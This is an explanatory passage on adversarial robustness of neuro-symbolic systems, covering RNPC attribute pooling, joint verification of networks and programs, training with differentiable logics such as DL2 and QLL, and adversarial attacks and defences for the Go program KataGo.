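### RNPC: pooling similar combinations

Chen and Zhao's robust neural probabilistic circuit, RNPC, changes how the system combines attributes after training but leaves training itself unchanged. Their example is a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attacker makes the network predict blue, most of the probability moves to (blue, circle, slash). An ordinary circuit is unlikely to link that combination to a no-entry sign, whereas RNPC treats it as a slight misreading of (red, circle, slash).

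How many misread attributes it can tolerate depends on $d$, the smallest number of attributes that separates two classes. RNPC pools combinations within a radius of

$$r=\Big\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

If every two classes differ in at least three attributes, then $r=1$, and a combination with one wrong attribute is still closer to its own class than to any other. Error-correcting codes use the same formula to repair damaged messages.

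Let $V_c$ be the combinations that are common in the data and most often belong to class $c$. The neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(c,r)$ contains these and all uncommon combinations that differ from one of them in at most $r$ attributes. RNPC scores each answer $y$ by

$$\Phi(y\mid x)=\sum_c P\big(A\in\mathcal{N}(c,r)\mid x\big)\sum_{a\in V_c}P(y\mid a)$$

and rescales the scores to add up to 1. Here $A$ is the combination of attributes in the image $x$.

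Suppose the attacked network gives red a probability of 0.1, and circle and slash 0.95 each. The exact combination (red, circle, slash) then has a probability of 0.09, but the probability that at most one attribute is wrong is 0.91, so the no-entry class keeps nearly all its weight.

On the pictures of five digits, where $d=5$ and $r=2$, RNPC stayed above 80% accuracy under the one-digit attack that had cut the ordinary circuit's accuracy to below 40%. When Chen and Zhao attacked two digits, RNPC was up to 37 points more accurate than the best rival. Its lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded $r$. RNPC and the ordinary circuit did equally well on synthetic faces. They were also similar on traffic signs, because an attack on one attribute spread to more attributes than the radius of 1 could absorb. Chen and Zhao's adversarial training reduced this spread.

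RNPC's clean accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary circuit's on these datasets. It was slightly more accurate on digits (99.5% versus 99.4% with five digits) and 0.08 points less accurate on traffic signs. In principle, pooling can reduce accuracy more, because it replaces the class probabilities for one combination with an average over all the common combinations in its group. Chen and Zhao prove that the loss of accuracy depends on how far these averages are from the true probabilities for the image. In an extreme test on five digits, they set $r$ to 5, so that every neighbourhood contained every combination. The answer then no longer depended on the image, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

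The main limitation is that many real tasks do not allow pooling. In ordinary addition, (3, 4) and (4, 4) differ in one digit but have different sums, so $d=1$ and $r=0$. The full German traffic-sign dataset also has a radius of 0. Chen and Zhao obtained larger radii by restricting which combinations appeared in their data. They suggest adding attributes to increase the distance, but this requires more labels. They also mention repeating an existing attribute, but if both copies come from the same network output, an attacker can change both at once.

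Their attacks targeted attributes, not the final class. An attacker who knew about the pooling could instead look for a change that moves just enough attributes towards one wrong class.

### Verifying the network and program together

Bound propagation can sometimes prove that a system is robust, which an attack can't do. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) extend this method from the network to the program. They compile the rules into a circuit in which multiplication stands for "and", addition for "or", and subtraction from 1 for "not". They join this circuit to the network, and a standard verification tool then calculates limits for the final probability from the limits on each pixel.

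In their driving example, a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must either brake or accelerate. One network detects the light and the car, and another chooses the action. The probability that their outputs obey the rules is

$$p=(1-p_{\text{car}})(1-p_{\text{red}})\,p_{\text{accelerate}}+p_{\text{brake}}$$

If $p$ stays above 0.5 for every allowed change to the image, the system passes.

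The calculated limits can be too wide. Suppose the probability that the road is clear is 0.5 and the probability of braking is between 0.6 and 0.7. The probabilities of braking and accelerating add up to one, so $p$ lies between 0.80 and 0.85. Range arithmetic gives 0.75 to 0.90 because it treats the two probabilities as if they vary independently. Computing exact limits can require checking every combination of the highest and lowest values of the circuit's inputs. For five digits with ten probabilities each, that is up to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, combinations.

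On digit addition with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, the fast approximate method verified nearly as many sums as exact calculation through the program. The fast method verified 90.6% of two-digit sums and 76.7% of five-digit sums, while exact calculation, with the same approximate limits for the network, verified 90.6% and 78.3%. At a limit of 0.01, exact calculation did not verify any five-digit sums within 72 hours.

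On dashcam images, verification took about 0.09 seconds per image but succeeded only for minute changes:

| ℓ∞ limit | Images verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest of these limits is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and about a thirtieth of 8/255.

The certificate is also limited because the rules apply to the networks' outputs rather than to the actual road scene. If an attack hides a red light from the detector and changes the other network's output to "accelerate", the outputs still satisfy the rules.

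Manginas and colleagues used standard training, which does nothing to keep the calculated limits narrow. They want to add certified training and expect it to make much larger changes verifiable.

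## Training networks to obey logical rules under attack

A developer can also train the network itself to obey a rule, so no separate program has to apply it. As in the alarm example, training adds a penalty to the loss when the network's output breaks the rule. An inner attack strengthens this training by searching for inputs, including ones outside the data, on which the network breaks the rule. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) uses the term "property-driven training" for training on a written rule, and contrasts it with Scallop and DeepProbLog, which reason with a network's outputs but do not directly restrict what the network learns.

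### Robustness as one rule among many

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, consider rules of the form

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where $P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ a requirement on the network's output. Robustness has this form. If an input lies within the allowed distance of a training image, the network must give it that image's label. Their training objective is

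$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\lambda)\max_{x'\in R(x)}\ell_Q(\theta,x')\Big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is the region in which $P$ holds, $\ell_Q$ measures how badly the output breaks the requirement, and $\lambda$ weights the ordinary loss on clean data. Each training step searches the region for the input that most violates the rule, then updates the network on that input and the clean one.

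Adversarial training is the special case in which $R(x)$ is the usual box around an image and $\ell_Q$ is the ordinary loss for the correct label. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. A $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a weighted sum of clean and adversarial losses, like that of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The search matters because a rule can hold on the data but fail on nearby inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites robustness as a property that networks cannot learn from data alone, since it concerns inputs outside the dataset. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) tested rules about similar classes on CIFAR-10, such as that a picture of a car must score higher as a truck than as a dog. An ordinary network satisfied the rules on 93.7% of images, but on only 50.5% when an attack searched the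 boxes around the images for violations. Training with the attack raised the rate under attack to 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 89.0%.

### Regions set by physical limits

The box around an image has the same width in every direction because every pixel value has the same scale. A controller's inputs may be distances, angles and speeds, each with its own unit and range. Flinkow and colleagues therefore allow any box, with separate lower and upper limits for each input, and PGD's projection keeps the inputs within those limits.

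One example is ACAS Xu, an experimental set of networks that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. One published rule covers a distant and much slower intruder, which is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. These conditions limit three inputs and leave the others at their full range. The attack can search the whole resulting box of inputs, rather than only the area around a particular training example.

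Boxes cannot express a condition that links two inputs, such as "the drone is above a sloping line". This condition depends on both the drone's height and its horizontal position, so the border of the region runs diagonally. Flinkow and colleagues approximate it by calculating the height limit from the horizontal position in the training example, which is exact only if the attack leaves that position unchanged. Other shapes could fit more closely but would take more computation.

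### Turning a formula into a loss

Suppose a rule says that if an intruder is near, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The network may still choose any of the four turns, so the requirement is an "or": at least one turn must score as high as "clear of conflict". (This assumes that the network advises the option with the highest score, and it ignores ties.)

A differentiable logic turns such a formula into a loss. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, describe its two components as a language for writing rules and a translation from that language into loss functions. In DL2, the translation is

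$$\ell(a\le b)=\max(a-b,0),\qquad \ell(A\text{ and }B)=\ell(A)+\ell(B),\qquad \ell(A\text{ or }B)=\ell(A)\cdot\ell(B)$$

These losses are never negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, while a product is zero if either part is. Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss of any formula is zero exactly when the formula holds.

For example, suppose the network wrongly advises "clear of conflict" with these scores:

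| Option | Score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0.5 | – |
| Weak left | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Strong left | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weak right | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Strong right | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0024. Its slope with respect to each shortfall is the product of the other three, which is 0.024 for "weak right" and 0.006 for "strong left". Training therefore focuses on the turn closest to 0.5. Once "weak right" reaches 0.5, its shortfall is zero and so is the whole loss. Adding the shortfalls instead of multiplying them would leave a loss of 0.9, even though the network now obeys the rule.

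A range should be written as two conditions joined by "and". If an output must lie between 0.184 and 0.19, a value of 0.192 satisfies the lower bound and exceeds the upper bound by 0.002, so the total loss is 0.002. DL2 handles "not" by rewriting the formula rather than through a separate operation, so "not ($a\le b$)" becomes "$b<a$".

### Searching for a violation

In the inner attack, Flinkow and colleagues maximise the rule's loss to search for the worst violation, while Fischer and colleagues minimise the loss of the rule's negation to search for any violation.

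An attack can search for a violation by maximising the DL2 loss of the rule or by minimising the loss of its negation. The choice matters when the network obeys the rule at the starting point. Suppose the rule says that "clear of conflict" must not score highest, and the network scores "weak right" 0.6, "clear of conflict" 0.5 and the other three turns less than 0.5. The rule's loss is zero there and at all nearby inputs, so an attack that maximises it has no gradient to follow. The negated rule, that "clear of conflict" beats all four turns, has a loss of 0.1, and the attack can follow its gradient to close the gap between the top two scores.

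Fischer and colleagues also found that the search works poorly if the limits on the input are part of the loss. The terms of the loss differ in size, and the attack tends to improve one but not the other. Fischer and colleagues therefore enforce the limits by projection, as PGD does. Each pass through the training data took roughly ten times as long with this search as in ordinary training, and twice as long for rules checked only on the training inputs.

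One of their CIFAR-10 results calls for caution. A network trained on a robustness rule obeyed it under attack for 99.95% of images but classified only 92.18% of clean images correctly. A rule that requires the correct label cannot hold for more images than the network classifies correctly, so either the rule's threshold was too low to ensure a correct answer or the attack missed many violations.

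### Fuzzy logics and an impossibility theorem

Fuzzy logics are older than neural networks. They give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training uses one minus this truth as the loss. They differ in how they calculate "and". The table compares three of them with a simple average:

| Method for "A and B" | Truths 0.1 and 0.2 | Truths 0.1 and 1.0 | Truths 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
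| Gödel: the smaller value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz: $a+b-1$, but at least 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Product: $ab$ | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average: $(a+b)/2$ | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

A training method should reward progress on either part of an "and" statement, a property called shadow-lifting. The Gödel version of "and" lacks this property. If the first part has a truth value of 0.2, raising the second from 0.2 to 1.0 changes nothing. The Łukasiewicz version has no gradient when the two values sum to less than 1. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) point out in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the product always responds, but only weakly when both parts are nearly false.

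Logicians also want "A and A" to be exactly as true as A (idempotence), and the grouping of several parts not to matter (associativity). The product is not idempotent, since it turns two truth values of 0.5 into 0.25. The average is idempotent but not associative. For the truth values 0, 0 and 1, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.5, while starting with the last two gives 0.25.

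No operation can have all three properties. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved this in 2020, and the argument is short. Write the operation as $\circ$ and let $c=a\circ b$. Associativity and idempotence give

$$a\circ c=a\circ(a\circ b)=(a\circ a)\circ b=a\circ b=c=c\circ c$$

If the result always rises when the first input rises, $a\circ c$ and $c\circ c$ can be equal only if $a=c$. The same argument applied to the second input gives $b=c$. So all three properties can hold only if $a$ and $b$ are always equal, which makes the operation useless.

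Every differentiable logic lacks at least one desirable property. The Gödel version lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 lacks idempotence, so writing a requirement twice doubles its loss. STL, which Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for rules about signals over time, lacks associativity and combines all the parts of a conjunction at once. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) used a proof assistant to check many such properties in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, and found and corrected errors in earlier publications.

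The best logic seems to depend on the rule. In their 2023 comparison, which involved no attack, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on a class-similarity rule for CIFAR-10. The ordinary network obeyed the rule on 48.7% of images, the DL2 network on 52.2% and the best fuzzy-logic network on 90.7%. On a rule about groups of traffic signs, DL2 reached 77.3% and the fuzzy logics between 74.2% and 78.4%. A poor choice of the rule's weight in the loss could reverse the ranking, so they tried 15 weights for each logic.

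### Four definitions of robustness

Before anyone can train or verify a network for robustness, they have to define it exactly. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions. Each must hold for every input $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean input $x$:

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct label has the highest score |
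| Strong classification robustness | The correct label has a probability above $\eta$, for example 0.52 |
| Standard robustness | $\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le\delta$ |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert\le K\lVert x'-x\rVert$ |

Some of these robustness properties imply others. A label with a probability above one half always has the highest score, so strong classification robustness implies classification robustness. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with $\delta=K\varepsilon$. The reverse is false, because under standard robustness the output can still jump after a tiny change to the input.

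Classification robustness and standard robustness do not imply each other. Suppose a network gives an image of a handwritten 7 a 51% probability of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the answer may flip to 9 although the output has barely changed. If another small change raises it to 91%, the answer stays the same although the output has changed a lot. A network can also be stable and wrong, since standard robustness does not depend on the correct label.

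Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grey pictures of clothes and shoes, using DL2 losses for three of the definitions. They then used a verifier called Marabou to look for proofs on 200 test images, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The table gives the share of images for which each property held:

| Property verified | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
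|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100.0% |
| Lipschitz | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training for standard robustness improved standard robustness but barely improved classification robustness. On traffic signs, even the network trained for Lipschitz robustness met the definition of standard robustness on 97.0% of images but that of classification robustness on only 4.5%.

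Casadio and colleagues conclude that developers should train for a stronger property than the one they want to verify. The numbers they chose may explain part of the benefit. With $K=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the Lipschitz rule let the output move by at most 1, while the standard rule allowed $\delta=10$, so the Lipschitz training was ten times stricter even at the edge of the box.

The strong classification rule may have failed for a similar reason. To suit the verifier, the networks produced raw scores between −100 and 100 instead of probabilities, so a score above 0.52 for the correct label did not ensure that it was the highest.

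### Digits and a gliding drone

In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues tested their framework on handwritten digits with a standard robustness rule. No output could move by more than 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. They measured how often the rule held for random changes and under a PGD attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Rule holds, random changes | Rule holds, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
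| Ordinary | 99.3% | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Fuzzy logic | 86.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% |

Testing the ordinary network with random changes again gave misleading results. The networks trained with DL2 and with fuzzy logic did about equally well under attack, but the fuzzy-logic network lost 13 percentage points of clean accuracy.

Flinkow and colleagues' second test was a controller for a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone should follow a straight descending line. The network takes six inputs, including speed, pitch and position, and steers by moving the drone's centre of mass. Its output ranges from 0.181 to 0.193. The researchers trained separate networks on four rules. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each rule held under attack, and the DL2 network's typical error as a share of the output range. The ordinary network's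 error was 3.0%.

| Rule | Ordinary | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | DL2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: output at least 0.187 | 34.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 5.5% |
| Near the line at a suitable pitch: output from 0.184 to 0.19 | 0% | 95.3% | 85.9% | 8.6% |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: output at most 0.187 | 0% | 95.3% | 92.2% | 10.2% |
| Near the line: Lipschitz robustness with $K=0.3$ | 0% | 71.9% | 93.8% | 15.4% |

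The networks obeyed the rules much more often but followed the training data less closely. This is partly because the rules are easy to satisfy without steering. A controller that always outputs 0.187 obeys all four rules under any attack. The clean loss has to prevent this, and the growing errors suggest that it only partly succeeded. The test was also small, probably 64 inputs, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/64.

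### Quantitative Linear Logic

DL2 stops training on an example as soon as the network obeys the rule there, even if only just. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, propose a logic, QLL, whose loss keeps falling. The loss of $a\le b$ is simply $a-b$, which is positive when the network breaks the rule and negative when it obeys with room to spare. For two parts with losses $u$ and $v$, the connectives are

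$$u\text{ and }v=\frac1p\log\big(e^{pu}+e^{pv}\big),\qquad u\text{ or }v=-\frac1p\log\big(e^{-pu}+e^{-pv}\big)$$

As $p$ grows, the loss for "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and the loss for "or" approaches the smaller, but at any finite $p$ both affect the result. Suppose the network breaks one requirement by 0.2 and meets another with 0.5 to spare. With $p=5$, the combined loss for "and" is 0.206. The broken requirement receives 97% of the gradient and the other 3%, so training mostly repairs the violation.

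QLL keeps associativity and shadow-lifting, so by the theorem it cannot be idempotent. Combining a loss with itself by "and" adds $(\log 2)/p$, or 0.14 when $p=5$. If the network meets two requirements with 0.1 to spare on each, the combined loss is 0.04, as if the network had broken the rule slightly. This error acts as a safety margin for "and", but it has the opposite sign for "or", so the loss can be negative even when neither part holds.

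The formula also leads back to ordinary adversarial training. Classification robustness requires the score $f_y$ of the correct label to be at least as high as every score $f_i$. With $p=1$, the QLL loss for this rule is

$$\log\sum_i e^{f_i-f_y}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}}$$

The right-hand side is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, the usual loss for a classifier. Training on this rule is therefore the same as training on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked images. With $p=5$, the formula differs only in multiplying the scores by five and dividing the loss by five.

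### Passing an attack and passing a proof

Flinkow and colleagues used the same written rule for training and verification. The developer states the rule, trains the network with it, and passes the network and the rule to a verifier. If the network fails, the developer retrains it and verifies it again.

Unlike an attack, a verifier covers every input in the box. For each image, it either proves the rule, finds a violation or reaches the time limit, here 30 seconds. The true share of robust images is at least the share proved robust, and at most that share plus the share that timed out.

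The table covers two rules. The first is classification robustness on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The second, tested on Fashion-MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, requires the correct label for a clothing image to score at least as high as every footwear label, and the correct label for a footwear image to score at least as high as every clothing label. Each network was tested with an attack based on its own logic and a common attack based on QLL. The figures are averages over five training runs, with standard deviations.

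| Rule and training | Withstood own attack | Withstood QLL attack | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Digits, Gödel | 94.7 ± 1.6% | 0.3 ± 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4 ± 0.5% |
| Digits, STL | 68.5 ± 34.9% | 8.2 ± 3.4% | 0.0% | 4.0 ± 6.2% |
| Digits, DL2 | 70.4 ± 34.0% | 23.1 ± 20.3% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4 ± 32.8% |
| Digits, QLL ($p=5$) | 67.7 ± 4.0% | 67.8 ± 4.0% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0 ± 28.8% |
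| Clothing, ordinary | – | 35.8 ± 11.1% | 19.0% | 1.8 ± 2.5% |
| Clothing, DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8 ± 7.8% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 36.6 ± 11.8% |
| Clothing, QLL ($p=1$) | 99.4 ± 0.2% | 99.4 ± 0.2% | 97.4 ± 2.5% | 2.0 ± 2.4% |

The Gödel network appeared robust on 94.7% of digits under its own attack but on almost none under the common attack. Both the training and the network's own attack failed because the Gödel loss gives too little gradient to follow, which is another case of gradient masking.

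On the clothing rule, QLL's lead over DL2 is too large for the undecided cases to explain. Even if the rule held in all of them, DL2 would average only 67.6%. However, QLL's 97.4% is the best result from the four values of $p$ that Flinkow and colleagues tried. With $p=5$, QLL averaged 87.2 ± 12.3%.

The digit result is less stable. DL2's average of 10.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.6, means that one run must have reached about 49%, above the QLL average, while the others were close to zero. The gap was clearer at half the perturbation limit, with proofs for 88.2 ± 2.7% of digits under QLL and 38.6 ± 40.9% under DL2. QLL's better proof rates came with slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, at 96.1% versus 97.6% on digits and 84.4% versus 87.4% on the clothing task.

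Part of the benefit comes from letting the loss fall below zero rather than from QLL's "and" and "or". A third rule uses neither connective and requires only that the correct label's raw score exceed 0.7. On digits, with changes of up to 0.1, QLL and STL both achieved 93.4 ± 9.4%, while DL2 achieved 24.2 ± 10.3%. Flinkow and colleagues call this rule strong classification robustness, but here it is weaker than Casadio and colleagues' version. A network that gives every label a score of 1 satisfies it without recognising anything.

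DL2 may also have been at a disadvantage, because the objective in this comparison maximises the loss of the rule, which gives DL2 no gradient where the rule already holds. Fischer and colleagues' original attack avoids this problem by using the negated rule. The study also had no baseline with standard PGD training. For the digit rule, QLL is almost the same as PGD training with some clean images, so its success there is more a sign of the other losses' weakness than of a new advantage over adversarial training. The clothing rule is better evidence for QLL, because ordinary adversarial training cannot express it directly.

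All the networks had only two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, because verification becomes impractical for larger networks. Even so, verification took almost nine days, while training took less than four. Flinkow and colleagues have not proved a bound that would let a developer infer from a low training loss that the rule holds, so verification is still necessary.

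## Go programs that combine a network with search

A search can catch a network's mistakes because it works out the consequences of a move under the exact rules before the program plays it. KataGo, David Wu's free Go program, combines a network with such a search and is stronger than the best human players. It is also the best-studied case of adversarial training in such a system. Wu and outside researchers have hardened it against a known attack, but new attackers have beaten each hardened version.

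### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. For any position, KataGo's network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimated probability of winning. The search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations. On each visit, the search follows one line of play to a new position, runs the network on it, and adds the result to the averages for the moves along the way. The number of visits per move measures the search effort.

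To decide which move to follow, programs of this kind pick the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

The search next visits the move $a$ with the highest score $Q(a) + cP(a)\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$, where $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $Q(a)$ is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions reached through it, $n(a)$ is its number of visits, $N$ is the total number of visits and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c=1$ and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 0.8, 90 visits and an average of 0.60. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 10 visits and an average of 0.65. A scores 0.688 and B scores 0.695, so the next visit goes to B, although the network rated A sixteen times as likely. KataGo uses a refined version of this rule.

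The search can overrule the network's first choice of move, but it does so by averaging the network's own estimates of who is winning. It needs no estimate when a line of play reaches the end of the game. The search applies the rules exactly, including which moves are legal and which stones are captured.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict the winner of each game and the moves that the search ranked highest. The improved network makes later searches stronger.

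Like AlphaGo, KataGo counts as neuro-symbolic under Kautz's broad scheme but probably not under the stricter definition, since it does not draw conclusions from logical formulas. It has an exact component that depends on a network's output, as the digit-adding programs do, and this dependence matters for robustness.

### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second Go program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They had grey-box access, so they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or gradients. The attacker started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones with more search. The attacker's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

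Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. With a hand-written rule against such passes, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the attacker.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group is captured and removed from the board. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties to capture it.

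KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, the network typically gives KataGo a winning probability above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the opponent captures the ring, when it is too late to save it.

This cyclic attack won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 36 games out of 50. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Without retraining, the attack also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

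People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat practically any opponent. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over people. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that no player had beaten KataGo in an official game until July 2026, when the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo won with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

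### Why Go should have been an easy case

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go to study defences because it seemed to favour the defender. Go programs play far better than people, whereas image classifiers and the language models of the time struggled to surpass human performance. An attacker can only make legal moves, and these are far fewer than the possible changes to an image or a prompt. Self-play also resembles adversarial training, since each side tries to beat the other.

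Go does not force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, unlike the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, because a perfect player would do well against both ordinary and adversarial opponents. The defenders also knew exactly which weakness to fix, and people can teach the remedy to beginners.

Go has no equivalent of an ℓ∞ limit, so Tseng and colleagues defined robustness in other ways. A robust program should not lose by making blunders that people would avoid. Training an attacker that beats it should take a lot of compute. More speculatively, extra search should let it correct its mistakes quickly.

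The inner attack takes much more computation in Go than for images. A PGD attack on an image takes a few gradient steps, but in Go the defender has to train an opponent, which can take hundreds of days on a graphics processor.

### Training from known positions

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included a mild form of adversarial training. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Both sides played on from there so the network could learn which side was winning. Online players found other cyclic positions, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

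This defeated the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the hardened versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues tested the December 2023 version of KataGo, after a year of this training. An updated cyclic attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. They also trained a second attacker, starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a different attack. This second attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, with only 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

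The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one stone back. The rule forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost survives. The search applies the rule, and the network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But superko seldom decides a game, so self-play probably did little to train the network to recognize when it matters.

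In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the updated cyclic attacker's rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The final stage of that attacker's training took 293 days on one graphics processor and used less than 1% as much compute as KataGo's training. The share was 9% including the earlier attackers it built on. The attacker was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped the run.

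### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the attacker, because a defender trained against one attack is likely to face a different one next. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the hardened KataGo.

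During the defender's turn, 18% of its games were against the attacker and 82% were self-play. Each self-play game provides twice as much data, because the network learns from both sides' moves, so about 90% of the data came from self-play. In trial runs, a self-play share of 80% or below often weakened KataGo's ordinary play, while a share of 95% or above slowed its progress against the attacker.

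In every round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, whose games remained in its training data. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, although the attackers' strategy was poor.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the ninth attacker against the final KataGo, which was not trained further in response. This attacker won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training compute was 26% of the defender's. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

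The repeated training also made the network slightly weaker in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat the hardened one in 66% of games. So although a perfect player faces no trade-off between strength and robustness, a real network may lose some strength as it becomes more robust.

Nine rounds may have been too few. The attacks took about 18 times as much compute as the defence, 5,114 processor-days compared with 282, and Tseng and colleagues ran out of budget. To save compute, they trained several of the middle attackers only against KataGo with little search. Three of those attackers did poorly against the versions they were meant to beat, so KataGo spent some rounds training against weak opponents. This amount of training was not enough, but more rounds with stronger attackers might be.

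### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo's network was convolutional, like those of the other Go programs with the same weakness. Convolutional layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, so information about a large ring has to pass through many layers before the network can treat the ring as one group. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained one from scratch through self-play.

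The transformer needed more search than KataGo to play equally well. With 32,768 visits, it was about as strong as the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. It had never trained on games played by convolutional networks, so it could not have copied the weakness from them.

The transformer still had the weakness. The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training, and an attacker that was trained further won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are short. It became more vulnerable to the original attacker during training as its ordinary play improved.

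The extra training for this attack took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer, and the attacker's total training compute was more than four times the transformer's. The result therefore shows that a transformer can have the same flaw, but gives little evidence about how much compute an attacker would need to exploit it in a transformer trained as long as KataGo.

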